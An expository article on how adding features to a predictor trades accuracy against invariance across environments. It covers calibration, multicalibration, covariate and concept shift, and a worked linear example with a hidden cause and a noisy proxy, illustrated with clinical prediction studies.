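# How adding input features trades a predictor's accuracy against its invariance across environments

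## What do accuracy, calibration and invariance mean for a predictor?

A predictor is a rule that turns input features, such as a patient's age and test results, into an estimate of an outcome, such as the chance of an infection. Analysts fit the rule to data from one setting, and people often use it in another, such as a different hospital, a later year or a different state. Out-of-distribution generalisation is the study of how well predictors work in these new settings. Their performance there depends largely on which features they use, because a feature that improves predictions in one place may do so only because of local practices.

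*Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* (Guedalia, Lipschuetz and colleagues, 2021) describes two models of the risk of an emergency caesarean. The first uses what staff know at admission. The second adds measurements from the labour, including fetal head station, a clinician's judgement of how far the baby's head has descended. On roughly 100,000 births at Hospital A, the admission model had an AUC of 0.82 and the labour model 0.86. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not; guessing gives 0.5.) Both models did about as well when the team moved them to Hospital B.

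The result was different in the other direction. The admission model trained at B still worked at A, but the labour model trained at B had an AUC of only 0.77 there, worse than the simpler model. The team thought head station was probably the cause. Staff at A used the whole scale from −3 to +3, while readings at B clustered between −2 and +2. Realigning the two scales brought the AUC back up to 0.82.

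Hospital B's model should use head station for patients at B. It is much less clear whether a model that also has to work at A should use it, and that could not have been determined from B's records alone.

The mere fact that someone ordered a test can pose the same problem. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, predicted catheter infections at a Belgian hospital. Their model did best when it had a flag for each missing value, reaching an AUC of up to 0.782, compared with up to 0.776 when they filled the gaps with the median or most common value. The gain is small but plausible, since doctors test the patients they worry about. In *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), measurements of the blood protein albumin were missing for 32.1% of the people who later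 declined and 51.4% of those who did not.

Testing habits differ between hospitals, though. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury*, found a standard blood-sugar measure missing for 44.3% of heart patients at one hospital in Yunnan and 82.6% at another. Across the five intensive-care databases in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, albumin was missing 42% to 99% of the time. Gao and colleagues warn that even a trivial rule, such as making nurses tick a box for every routine check, could remove the signal in their flags.

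Removing every feature that might be unstable across environments is a poor way to choose a predictor's inputs. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue that sites differ so much in how, when and which observations staff record that hardly any recorded variable looks stable. They say that removing all the unstable variables "could have a disastrous effect" on performance. In *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) made the trade-off between accuracy and invariance precise by treating the choice of features as a filter on information. Their result requires exact definitions of accuracy, calibration and invariance.

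### Accuracy at a level of information

X denotes all the features together, and Y denotes the outcome. An environment is a setting with its own joint distribution of X and Y. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) counts locations, times, measuring circumstances and experimental conditions as environments, so one hospital before and after a software change counts as two environments. The source is the distribution the training data come from, and it may pool several environments. The target is the distribution on which the predictor is used.

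Accuracy here means low squared-error risk. For a predictor f and a distribution P,

R_P(f) = E_P[(Y − f(X))²].

A 0.9 forecast of illness contributes a squared error of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 to the average if the patient falls ill and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if the patient stays well.

The level of information, Φ, is the part of X that the predictor may use, usually a subset of the features. At a given level the predictor has to return the same number c for all cases that look alike through Φ. Among those cases the average of (Y − c)² equals the variance of Y plus the squared gap between c and the mean of Y. No choice of c touches the variance, so the best choice is the mean. The best predictor at level Φ is therefore the source average of Y given Φ:

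f_Φ = E[Y | Φ].

If Φ contains no features, f_Φ is the constant E[Y], and if Φ contains all of X, f_Φ is E[Y | X]. Adding features to Φ never raises risk on the source. But f_Φ predicts the source average of Y given Φ, which may differ from the average on the target.

These definitions concern whole distributions, as if data were unlimited, so they leave out overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in a finite sample and does badly even on fresh data from the same hospital. Lasko and colleagues suspect that a noticeable share of reported transport failures are really overfitting. The trade-off between accuracy and invariance, however, would remain even with infinite data.

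### Calibration, for everyone and for groups

A predictor f is calibrated if, among all cases where it predicts v, the average outcome is v. In symbols, E[Y | f(X) = v] = v for every v that f returns. If a calibrated model gives a thousand patients a 20% risk, about 200 of them should have the outcome.

This is a weak demand. Take the constant predictor f(X) = E[Y], which gives every patient the overall average. It returns only one value, and the average outcome among the cases with that value, meaning everybody, is E[Y]. It is perfectly calibrated and useless for deciding whom to treat. What it lacks is refinement, the degree to which a calibrated predictor separates cases with different expected outcomes. (Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use the word sharpness.)

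f_Φ is calibrated on the source at every level. Cases with the same value of f_Φ may differ in Φ, but within each group that shares a value of Φ, the mean outcome equals f_Φ, so the mean over all these cases equals it too. Ordinary calibration on the source therefore cannot be used to choose a level.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, came at the weakness from the side of fairness. A lender could give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low chance of repaying, equal to the community's average. The scores would be calibrated for that community, and its creditworthy members would still lose out. Their remedy, multicalibration, asks for calibration within every group in a chosen collection, overlapping groups included. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, a predictor f is multicalibrated when

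E[(Y − f(X)) h(X) | f(X)] = 0

for every grouping function h in the chosen class. In the simplest case h(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else.

Two cities from an example in Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the formula. Over ten winter days, it rains on eight in city A and on two in city B. Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the city always says 0.5. Rain falls on ten of the twenty days, so the forecast is calibrated. Now let h be 1 for city A and 0 for city B. Half the days are in A, where the outcome exceeds the forecast by 0.3 on average, so the left side of the formula is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. For city B it is −0.15, so the forecast fails for both cities. If the forecaster knows the city and says 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, both values are zero.

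The repair required an extra feature, and calibration for finer groups tends to require more information. If the class contains every function of X, the only multicalibrated predictor is E[Y | X], which conditions on all of X.

A grouping function can also weight cases unequally without excluding any. An important example is the density ratio, the target density divided by the source density, which reweights source data to match the target. If the source and target differ only in the distribution of their features, a predictor that satisfies the formula with h equal to this ratio stays calibrated on the target.

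### Invariance

A classifier can be calibrated on pooled data but miscalibrated in each environment. In an example from Wald and colleagues, a classifier assigns a 0.9 chance of illness to some patients in two hospitals. In one hospital 85% of them turn out to be ill, and in the other 95%. With equal numbers of these patients in each hospital, the pooled rate is 90%, which matches the prediction even though neither hospital's rate does. The rate in a third hospital could be even further from 90%.

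A level Φ is invariant when E[Y | Φ] is the same function in every environment considered. Arjovsky and colleagues instead require that a single prediction rule on top of Φ be optimal in all the environments at once. The two definitions are equivalent for squared loss, as *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) proves. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, use a stricter definition that requires the whole distribution of Y given Φ to match across environments. This stricter definition fails if, for example, outcomes are noisier in one environment but have the same average given Φ. The best predictor under squared loss does not change in that case, so the looser definition is enough here.

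The comparison makes sense only for values of Φ that occur in both environments. If one hospital never records a head station of −3, nobody can say what a −3 would have meant there. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in Y given X is ill-defined in such cases.

An invariant predictor is not necessarily useful either. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a predictor that uses no features can be invariant but has very little predictive power. Even this predictor is invariant only if the average outcome is the same in every environment, which is not the case when some hospitals have sicker patients than others.

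### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of features and outcome combines the distribution of the features with the distribution of the outcome given the features. Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the features changes. Wald and colleagues give the example of smoking and lung cancer. One hospital may serve many more smokers than another, but smoking is equally harmful in both. A predictor that has learned the risk for smokers and for non-smokers at one hospital needs no correction at the other.

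Under concept shift the second part changes, so the same features go with different outcomes. A change in how data are recorded is enough to cause it. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) worked with a health provider whose records marked 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19. Public data put the region's true vaccination rate between 75.7% and 90.3%. The records were too low because many people got their shots elsewhere. If the true rate among the provider's patients was 80% and every mark was correct, about two thirds of the unmarked patients were vaccinated. If the provider then added a vaccination question to its intake form and everyone answered, only unvaccinated patients would be unmarked. The expected severity of illness for unmarked patients would jump, even though nobody's health had changed. Head station may be another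 example, if staff at B recorded −2 for births that staff at A would have recorded as −3.

A predictor's features partly determine which of the two shifts it faces. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the predictor also receives an indicator of whether each value was recorded, a change in recording rates becomes a covariate shift, and the best predictor stays the same. Their proof assumes that whether a value is missing is random or depends only on features that are always recorded. This assumption will often fail when doctors order tests based on a suspicion.

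Concept shift is common in tables of records like these. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), covariate shift prevails in image recognition, where people label a given picture consistently, while tabular data have missing variables and hidden confounders. Consistent with this, models in *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* generally did worse at other sites, and reweighting the data to correct for covariate shift hardly helped. Reweighting by features cannot reproduce a concept shift, because it doesn't change the distribution of the outcome given the features. Wu and colleagues therefore extend grouping functions to depend on the outcome as well, as h(X, Y).

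### A running example

A small model from Zuo and Wang, with the letters changed, has all of these ingredients:

Y = U + A + noise

Z = U − A + noise

A and U both cause the outcome, but the analyst observes A and not U. Z causes nothing, but it is a proxy for U because it carries information about it. In the source, U, A and the two noise terms are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. In a hospital, A might be a patient's age, U an underlying state of the body, and Z a laboratory value that reflects both.

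With no features, the best prediction of Y is E[Y] = 0. With {A}, it is A, since U and the noise average zero whatever A is. With {A, Z}, adding A to Z gives U plus noise. U and that noise have equal variance, so the best guess of U is (A + Z)/2, and the best prediction of Y is A + (A + Z)/2 = (3A + Z)/2. The proxy Z alone is no better than no features, because U moves Y and Z in the same direction, A moves them in opposite directions, and the two effects cancel exactly.

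Each new environment comes from changing one variable in the source. The table gives E[Y | Φ] in the source and after each of three such changes.

| Level Φ | Source | A varies more | Mean of U moves from 0 to μ | Z gets extra noise of variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | μ | 0 |
| {A} | A | A | A + μ | A |
| {A, Z} | (3A + Z)/2 | (3A + Z)/2 | (3A + Z + μ)/2 | (5A + Z)/4 |

Extra variation in A is a pure covariate shift, and all three levels are invariant to it. A change in the mean of the hidden cause breaks all three, including {A}, even though A causes Y. Extra noise on the proxy is a concept shift for a predictor that uses {A, Z} but does not affect one that uses only A. The equation that produces Y is the same in every column.

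## Why does more information help while the environment stays the same?

When the target environment is the same as the source, adding features can't raise the best predictor's risk. A predictor given a patient's age and a laboratory value can ignore the laboratory value, so the best predictor from both is at least as good as the best predictor from age alone.

### The gain in squared error

Let Λ be a level of information and Φ a larger level that contains it, as {A, Z} contains {A}. The error of the smaller predictor splits into two parts:

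Y − f_Λ = (Y − f_Φ) + (f_Φ − f_Λ).

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

R(f_Λ) = R(f_Φ) + E[(f_Φ − f_Λ)²] + 2E[(Y − f_Φ)(f_Φ − f_Λ)].

The last term is zero. Among cases with the same value of Φ, both predictions are constant, because Φ contains Λ. Y − f_Φ averages zero among those cases, because f_Φ is their mean outcome. The product therefore averages zero for every value of Φ, and so it does overall. This leaves

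R(f_Λ) − R(f_Φ) = E[(f_Φ − f_Λ)²] ≥ 0.

Adding a feature lowers the expected squared error by the mean squared change in the prediction. If a new feature moves every patient's predicted risk up or down by 10 percentage points, the expected squared error falls by 0.01. Tasche (2021) proves this identity for yes-or-no outcomes in *Calibrating sufficiently*, and the same steps work for any outcome with finite variance.

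In the running example, U, A and the noise each contribute 1 to the variance of Y. With no features, the risk equals the full variance of Y, which is 3. With {A}, the error is U plus noise, so the risk is 2.

For {A, Z}, write e_Y and e_Z for the noise in Y and in Z. The error of the predictor (3A + Z)/2 is

Y − (3A + Z)/2 = (U − e_Z)/2 + e_Y.

The risk is the variance of this error, (1 + 1)/4 + 1 = 1.5.

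The formula for the gain gives the same results. Adding A to an empty feature set changes the prediction by A, which has mean square 1. Then adding Z changes the prediction by a further (A + Z)/2 = (U + e_Z)/2, which has mean square 0.5.

How much a feature helps depends on which other features the predictor already uses. Z lowers the risk by 0.5 when A is available but is useless on its own, so an analyst who tested the features one at a time would discard it.

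### Other ways of scoring a forecast

*The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) extends the result beyond squared error, proving it for ideal forecasts and a wide family of scores. An information set is everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast, such as a level Φ or the past prices of a share. An ideal forecast is the true distribution of the outcome given the information set.

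A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a higher expected penalty. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), in 1950 Glenn Brier became the first to look for a score that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. The score he proposed, the squared error of the stated probability, is strictly proper. So is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

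Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule for probabilities. Someone who believes rain has a 70% chance and announces p expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, so announcing 100% minimizes the expected penalty. Under squared error, announcing 70% minimizes it.

Holzmann and Eulert proved that, under a proper scoring rule, if one information set contains another, the ideal forecast from the larger set has an expected penalty no higher than the ideal forecast from the smaller. This is again because the better-informed forecaster could ignore the extra information and issue the forecast from the smaller set. The ideal forecast from the larger set minimises the expected penalty given everything in that set, so it does at least as well as that alternative.

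If the rule is strictly proper, the two penalties are equal only when the outcome is independent of the added information given the old, so the forecast never changes. For the squared error of a single predicted number, the gain is zero whenever the added information leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose a pressure reading indicates how variable tomorrow's temperature will be, but not whether it will be warmer or colder. The reading improves the logarithmic score of a full forecast distribution but doesn't reduce the squared error of a point prediction.

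Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, use a version of the theorem to design payments for people who grade essays or answer questions. They assume that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how the signals and the answer are related (a common prior). Without some such assumption, a person with more information but false beliefs could easily do worse than someone with less.

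The theorem also requires one feature set to contain the other, so it does not rank age alone against blood pressure alone. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) gives an example of two calibrated predictors where the one with more total information is the worse choice. This can happen because total information is an average over everybody, while a decision may depend on the predictions for only some people. The predictor with more information is a safe choice when it refines the other, meaning that wherever the coarser one predicts v, the finer one's predictions average v. f_Φ always refines f_Λ when Φ contains Λ.

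### What extra features do for calibration

Adding features does not make a predictor better calibrated in the ordinary sense, because every f_Φ is already perfectly calibrated on the source. This includes the predictors 0, A and (3A + Z)/2, although their risks are 3, 2 and 1.5.

Banks face the same problem when they check their risk forecasts. Value at risk is a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for instance on 1% of days. A bank can meet that target with a fixed figure or with one it updates daily as market volatility changes. As Holzmann and Eulert point out, more information therefore should not be expected to bring the share of days with larger losses any closer to 1%. A suitable score does distinguish between such forecasts. For one-day forecasts of the German DAX index, a model that tracked recent volatility had a mean penalty of 4.24, compared with 5.87 for forecasts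 based on the overall spread of the last 500 daily returns.

Extra features add refinement, along with calibration for the finer groups they define. In the running example, A + Z is positive in half of all cases. Outcomes in that half exceed the prediction A by 0.56 on average, at every value of A, and outcomes in the other half fall short by the same amount. These errors cancel, so A is calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. The predictor (3A + Z)/2, which also uses Z, is calibrated for each group.

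Among cases that share a value of Φ, the smaller predictor f_Λ misses the mean outcome by f_Φ − f_Λ. Therefore, E[(f_Φ − f_Λ)²] is both the amount by which the extra features reduce risk and the mean squared calibration error of f_Λ across the groups that Φ defines.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turn this connection into a guarantee for groups such as men and women. If the features include group membership, the best predictor is calibrated within each group. More generally, under squared loss, a predictor's average calibration gap across the groups is at most four times the square root of its excess risk over the best predictor that uses all the features and group membership. An excess risk of 0.0001 therefore keeps the average gap to at most 0.04. The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up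 1% of the population, the same excess risk allows a gap of up to 0.2.

They also tested the idea on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. As they removed features, the loss rose, and group membership added more information about income beyond the score. Removing only the group variable made little difference, probably because the other features revealed much of it.

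Wu and colleagues show that even E[Y | X], which uses all the features, need not be calibrated for groups defined partly by the outcome.

### Three parts of squared error

Calibration and refinement fit together in a single formula. For a predictor f, let C = E[Y | f(X)] be the average outcome among cases with the same prediction, and let Q = E[Y | X] be the best prediction from all the features. Then

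E[(Y − f)²] = E[(f − C)²] + E[(C − Q)²] + E[(Y − Q)²].

The terms on the right are the calibration error, the missing refinement and the irreducible noise. The proof uses the earlier one twice, first to replace f with C and then C with Q. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the corresponding formula for every proper score. Tasche calls the middle term grouping loss, while *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) uses "refinement error" for the middle and last terms together.

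The table splits the source risk of four predictors in the running example, where the features are A and Z.

| Predictor | Calibration error | Missing refinement | Irreducible noise | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2A | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| (3A + Z)/2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The predictor 2A uses a relevant feature but exaggerates its effect so much that its risk equals that of a predictor that uses no features. Recalibration, which replaces each prediction with the average outcome for that prediction, turns 2A into A and removes the calibration error. The 0.5 due to missing information remains, because that information is in Z. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that a recalibration that preserves the order of the predictions also leaves the AUC unchanged, apart from ties.

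Tasche warns that the common practice of building a score and then calibrating it can hide such a loss. The calibrated score will look fine on a calibration plot even if the original score grouped together cases with very different probabilities. No loss occurs if the score ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities.

"Irreducible" means that no predictor using only the available features can achieve a lower risk. If the analyst could also observe U, only the noise in Y would remain and the risk would fall from 1.5 to 1.

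### Predictors fitted to limited data

The results so far are for ideal predictors, which use the true averages. In practice, analysts have to estimate those averages, and each extra feature adds something to estimate. Suppose they fit one weight per feature by least squares in the running example, with no intercept. With n training cases and p features, the expected risk on new cases is the ideal risk multiplied by 1 + p/(n − p − 1).

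With five training cases, {A} has an expected risk of 2.67 and {A, Z} has 3, so adding the proxy Z makes predictions worse. The two tie at 2.5 with six cases, and {A, Z} is better from seven onwards. When the added features are irrelevant, many more cases are needed before the larger set does better. If the analysts have 100 cases and add 50 pure-noise features to A and Z, the expected risk is 3.16, which is worse than using no features at all. The fitted predictions are also poorly calibrated. They are too extreme, with outcomes on average only about half as far from zero as predicted.

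Holzmann and Eulert found a case in real data where extra information did not reliably improve forecasts. They forecast the value at risk of twelve portfolios of two German shares each, using either the portfolio's own past returns or the separate returns of both shares. The second information set contains the first, but it gave a worse mean score in five of the twelve portfolios, and none of the twelve differences was statistically significant. In their simulations, where they knew the true model for the separate shares, the larger set cut the mean penalty by at most 6%. Errors in fitting a more complicated model to 500 days of data could easily cancel a gain that small.

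Adding features can also improve a model's fit while worsening its calibration. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, predicted which Californian households had a tablet computer, using survey data on 134,094 households. Eleven features reduced the test error from 0.347 to 0.249. But the model's miscalibration was 0.057 on a scale from 0 to 1, while chance alone would produce about 0.005. Predicting the overall ownership rate for every household would have been calibrated, apart from chance error. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the miscalibration, given so many households. The model used only ten shallow decision trees, which may have left its predictions too close to the average. Recalibration reduced the miscalibration to 0.004 and the test error to 0.243.

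More data can remove the estimation problem, but the proof also requires f_Φ to be the mean of Y given Φ on the same distribution that defines the risk. That condition makes the cross term zero, and source data can't guarantee it on a target. If the mean is different there, the cross term may not be zero, and the larger set of features may have the higher risk.

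## When does an added feature hurt in a new environment, and when does it help?

When a hospital adopts a model from elsewhere, the model usually keeps the weights that its developers fitted to their own patients. Whether an extra feature improves predictions in the new place depends on what is different there. In the running example, the source-fitted predictors are 0 with no features, A with {A}, and (3A + Z)/2 with {A, Z}. With e_Y and e_Z for the noise in Y and Z, their errors are

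- no features: U + A + e_Y
- {A}: U + e_Y
- {A, Z}: (U − e_Z)/2 + e_Y

These formulas come from the equations for Y and Z alone, so they still hold if the distribution of A, U or the noise changes. Each predictor's risk is the variance of its error plus the square of its mean error.

| Change from the source | No features | {A} | {A, Z} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of A moves from 0 to 2 | 7 | 2 | 1.5 |
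| Mean of U moves from 0 to 2 | 7 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Z gets extra noise of variance 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

If A is age, the patients in the first new environment are older. The average outcome is now 2, but the predictor without features still predicts 0. This adds 2² = 4 to its risk. The other two predictors adjust for age, so A doesn't appear in their errors.

In the second new environment, the patients have a worse underlying state U, which nobody records. The predictor that uses only A does not reflect this change, so its average error is 2 and its risk also rises by 4. The laboratory value Z rises by 2 along with U, and since Z has a weight of 1/2, the full predictor's output rises by 1. This leaves an average error of 1, which adds only 1 to its risk. The advantage of including Z grows from 0.5 in the source to 3.5, even though neither {A} nor {A, Z} is invariant here.

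In the last environment, the laboratory measures Z with a less precise machine. Y and A are unchanged, so the first two risks stay the same. Half of each error in Z carries over into the full predictor's output, so extra noise of variance 4 adds (1/2)² × 4 = 1 to its risk. It now does worse than the predictor that ignores Z.

Knight, Jobe and Duan (2025), in *Fast and robust invariant generalized linear models*, warn that a spurious feature may improve accuracy in one environment but will probably make a model less transferable. They call a feature spurious if it is correlated with the part of the outcome that the invariant features don't explain. Z is spurious by this definition because it is correlated with U, yet it improves predictions in two of the three new environments.

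The cross term from the proof about added information accounts for the difference. Let d = (U + e_Z)/2 be the amount by which Z changes the prediction. On any distribution, the gain from including Z is

R(f_{A}) − R(f_{A,Z}) = E[d²] + 2E[(Y − f_{A,Z}) d].

In the source environment, this sum is 0.5 + 0. After the shift in U it is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, and after the noise on Z it is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The first term is the mean square change that Z makes to the predictions, which is 1.5 in both new environments, and the second is the cross term. When U has shifted, the changes are in the right direction but too small, so the remaining error has the same sign as the change and the cross term is positive. When Z is noisier, the changes are too large, and the cross term is negative.

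### How much noise can a proxy take?

If the extra noise on Z has variance s², the risk of the full predictor is 1.5 + s²/4. This exceeds 2, the risk of {A}, when s² is above 2, and exceeds 3, the risk of using no features, when s² is above 6.

Zuo and Wang derive a general version of this threshold. Let β be the weight on Z after pooled training, and let m be the difference between the mean of U in the new environment and its mean in training. Dropping Z gives a lower risk exactly when

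Var(Z) − Var(A) > [2 + (2 − β)m²]/β.

In the running example, β is 1/2 and the left side is 2 + s², so when m = 0, adding Z hurts if s² > 2. Extra variation in A raises both variances equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. A shift in the mean of U makes Z more valuable. If that mean has also moved by 2, adding Z hurts only when the variance of its extra noise exceeds 14.

The weight β depends on the training data. If the extra noise in Z had an average variance of 2 across the training environments, pooled training would have given Z a weight of 1/4, and the threshold would be s² > 6. A model trained on noisier readings relies on them less, so its error grows less when they become noisier still.

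Zuo and Wang's formula keeps the variance of U at 1. If the variance changes to v, {A} has a risk of v + 1 and {A, Z} has a risk of (v + 1)/4 + 1, so adding Z increases the risk when v is below 1/3. In a hospital where all patients have the same U, the risks are 1 and 1.25, because Z gives no useful information there but the predictor still responds to its noise. A change in a hidden cause's variance can therefore make its proxy harmful even if the proxy depends on the cause in the same way as before.

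### Overconfidence

At s² = 4, the full predictor f is overconfident. Its variance is 2.5 and its covariance with Y is 1.5, and since everything here is normal with mean zero,

E[Y | f] = (1.5/2.5) f = 0.6 f.

The predictor was perfectly calibrated on the source, but cases with a prediction of 5 now have an average outcome of 3, and cases with a prediction of −5 have an average of −3.

Z still contains useful information in this environment. With labelled data from the new hospital, an analyst could refit the predictor to A + (A + Z)/6, which has a risk of 1.83, lower than the 2 for {A}. A refitted predictor with Z beats {A} at any finite level of noise. Without refitting, Z does harm because its weight is 1/2 instead of 1/6.

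Recalibration does not fully fix this. Multiplying every prediction by 0.6 restores calibration and lowers the risk from 2.5 to 2.1, which is still higher than the risk with {A} alone. The scaling also shrinks the contribution of A, which was already correct.

Clinical models often face this kind of change. Research staff often average several blood-pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while in ordinary practice the devices and the available time vary. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated the effect of such differences on logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities. With one predictor and less precise measurements in the new setting, the AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 on average, and the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities rose from 0.204 to 0.257. That error is slightly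 worse than the 0.25 from giving everyone a 50% risk, which was about the actual rate of the outcome among the simulated patients. The median calibration slope, which corresponds to the 0.6 above but applies to log-odds, was 0.38.

Better measurements also upset calibration. When the new setting measured the predictor more precisely, the AUC rose from 0.655 to 0.745, but the median calibration slope was 3.1, so the predictions were much too cautious. The effect is milder in the running example. If Z loses all its noise, the full predictor's risk falls from 1.5 to 1.25, but outcomes are 1.2 times as far from zero as the predictions. A hospital that checked only the AUC or the risk would see an improvement and might miss the miscalibration.

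Luijken and colleagues also found that the performance of a model with two predictors dropped less in a new setting if one of them was still measured the same way. Constant errors had a different effect from random ones. If the new setting's readings were all too high by the same amount, the model overestimated everyone's risk but ranked the patients as well as before.

### Why leaving out a cause can destroy invariance

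A predictor based on the cause A might seem safe, since the equation for Y never changes. But the equation also contains U, and a predictor that doesn't have U must average over it:

P_e(Y | A) = ∫ P(Y | A, U) P_e(U | A) dU.

The subscript e marks what may depend on the environment. The first factor in the integral, the causal mechanism, stays fixed. The second factor is the distribution of the hidden cause among cases with the same A, and it can differ between hospitals. *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2025) starts from the same formula for a confounder, a hidden variable that affects both the features and the outcome.

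In the running example the formula reduces to

E_e[Y | A] = A + E_e[U | A].

The level {A} is therefore invariant exactly when the average of U at each value of A is the same in every environment. Moving the mean of U by 2 breaks this, as the table showed. A change in the dependence between A and U can also break it. Suppose each keeps its distribution but their correlation is now 0.5, perhaps because older patients at the new hospital tend to be sicker. Then E[U | A] = A/2, and the best prediction from A is 1.5A instead of A. Someone who compared only the distributions of age at the two hospitals, or only those of the underlying state, would find no difference.

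In this case, the source-fitted predictors have the same risks as before, 2 for {A} and 1.5 for {A, Z}, because their errors don't contain A. The loss of invariance shows up as miscalibration and as a higher risk than necessary for {A}, since predicting 1.5A would have had a risk of 1.75 instead of 2. A stable risk is therefore weak evidence that the relationship between the features and the outcome is stable.

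When the analyst leaves out an observed cause, it acts like a hidden one. This is why the predictor without features failed when the mean of A changed.

Hidden causes can reverse the apparent effect of a feature. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated several environments in which an outcome Y depends on a feature X and a hidden confounder U, whose mean differs between environments. Y increased with X within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data had a negative slope. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and can arise if, for example, U lowers Y in the environments where X is high.

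Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, let the regression recover the right direction, because they helped identify the environment and so gave indirect information about U. Adding a proxy for U improved the predictions further, and a model that had U itself predicted best.

A change in the variance of a hidden cause can also make a feature set lose its invariance. If the variance of U becomes v, E[Y | A] is still A, but the best weight on Z changes from 1/2 to v/(1 + v). So {A} is invariant and {A, Z} is not, even though the shift is in the hidden cause, not the proxy. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) similarly proves that in linear models with a hidden confounder, a change in the confounder's variances and covariances changes the best linear predictor, and that reweighting by features does not correct this.

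A noisy proxy can only partly make up for a missing cause. When the mean of U moved by 2, adding Z removed half of the average error because half of the variance in A + Z comes from U and half from noise. If Z had been noiseless in the source, the full predictor would have followed U exactly and the average error would have been zero. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) finds a similar limit for a method that uses proxies during training to protect a linear model against shifts. With a noisy proxy, the method guards against a smaller set of shifts than it would with the variable itself. How much smaller depends on how noisy the proxy is, and analysts can't determine that from a single proxy.

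### A criterion from the chain rule

We can use mutual information to determine exactly when adding a feature increases concept shift. I(Y; E) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning E, and it is zero if the two are independent. I(Y; E | X) is the average reduction when X is already known.

Let E be the environment a case comes from. Then I(Y; E | X) measures concept shift, because it is zero exactly when the distribution of Y given X is the same in every environment. This condition matches the stricter definition of invariance, which covers the whole distribution of Y.

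Now consider adding Z to X. The chain rule of mutual information says that the information in two variables together is the information in the first plus whatever the second adds to it. It doesn't matter which comes first, so

I(Y, Z; E | X) = I(Y; E | X) + I(Z; E | X, Y)

I(Y, Z; E | X) = I(Z; E | X) + I(Y; E | X, Z).

The right sides must be equal. Rearranging them gives the change in concept shift from adding Z:

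I(Y; E | X, Z) − I(Y; E | X) = I(Z; E | X, Y) − I(Z; E | X).

Adding Z to the predictor increases concept shift between hospitals if Z is more helpful for guessing which hospital a patient comes from when the outcome is known than when it is unknown. Concept shift falls if Z is less helpful when the outcome is known.

The first case is the extra noise on Z, with X = A. Among patients with the same A, the variance of Z is 2 in the source and 6 in the target, a ratio of 3. Knowing the outcome Y as well gives information about U, which lowers both variances by 0.5, to 1.5 and 5.5, and raises the ratio to about 3.7. Z therefore distinguishes the hospitals better when Y is known, so adding Z increases concept shift. Concept shift was zero before Z was added, so it could not have fallen.

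When the mean of U shifts by 2, adding Z instead reduces concept shift. Among patients with the same A, the two hospitals' average values of Z are 2 apart, or 1.41 standard deviations. Among patients who also have the same Y, the averages are only 1 apart, or 0.82 standard deviations, because Y also shifts with U and so already provides some of the information about the hospital that Z would.

The criterion concerns invariance, and its sign can differ from the sign of the change in risk. Extra noise of variance 1 on Z raises concept shift above zero, but the full predictor's risk is then 1.75, which is still lower than the risk of 2 without Z. An analyst who rejected every feature that increased concept shift would discard Z while it still reduces risk.

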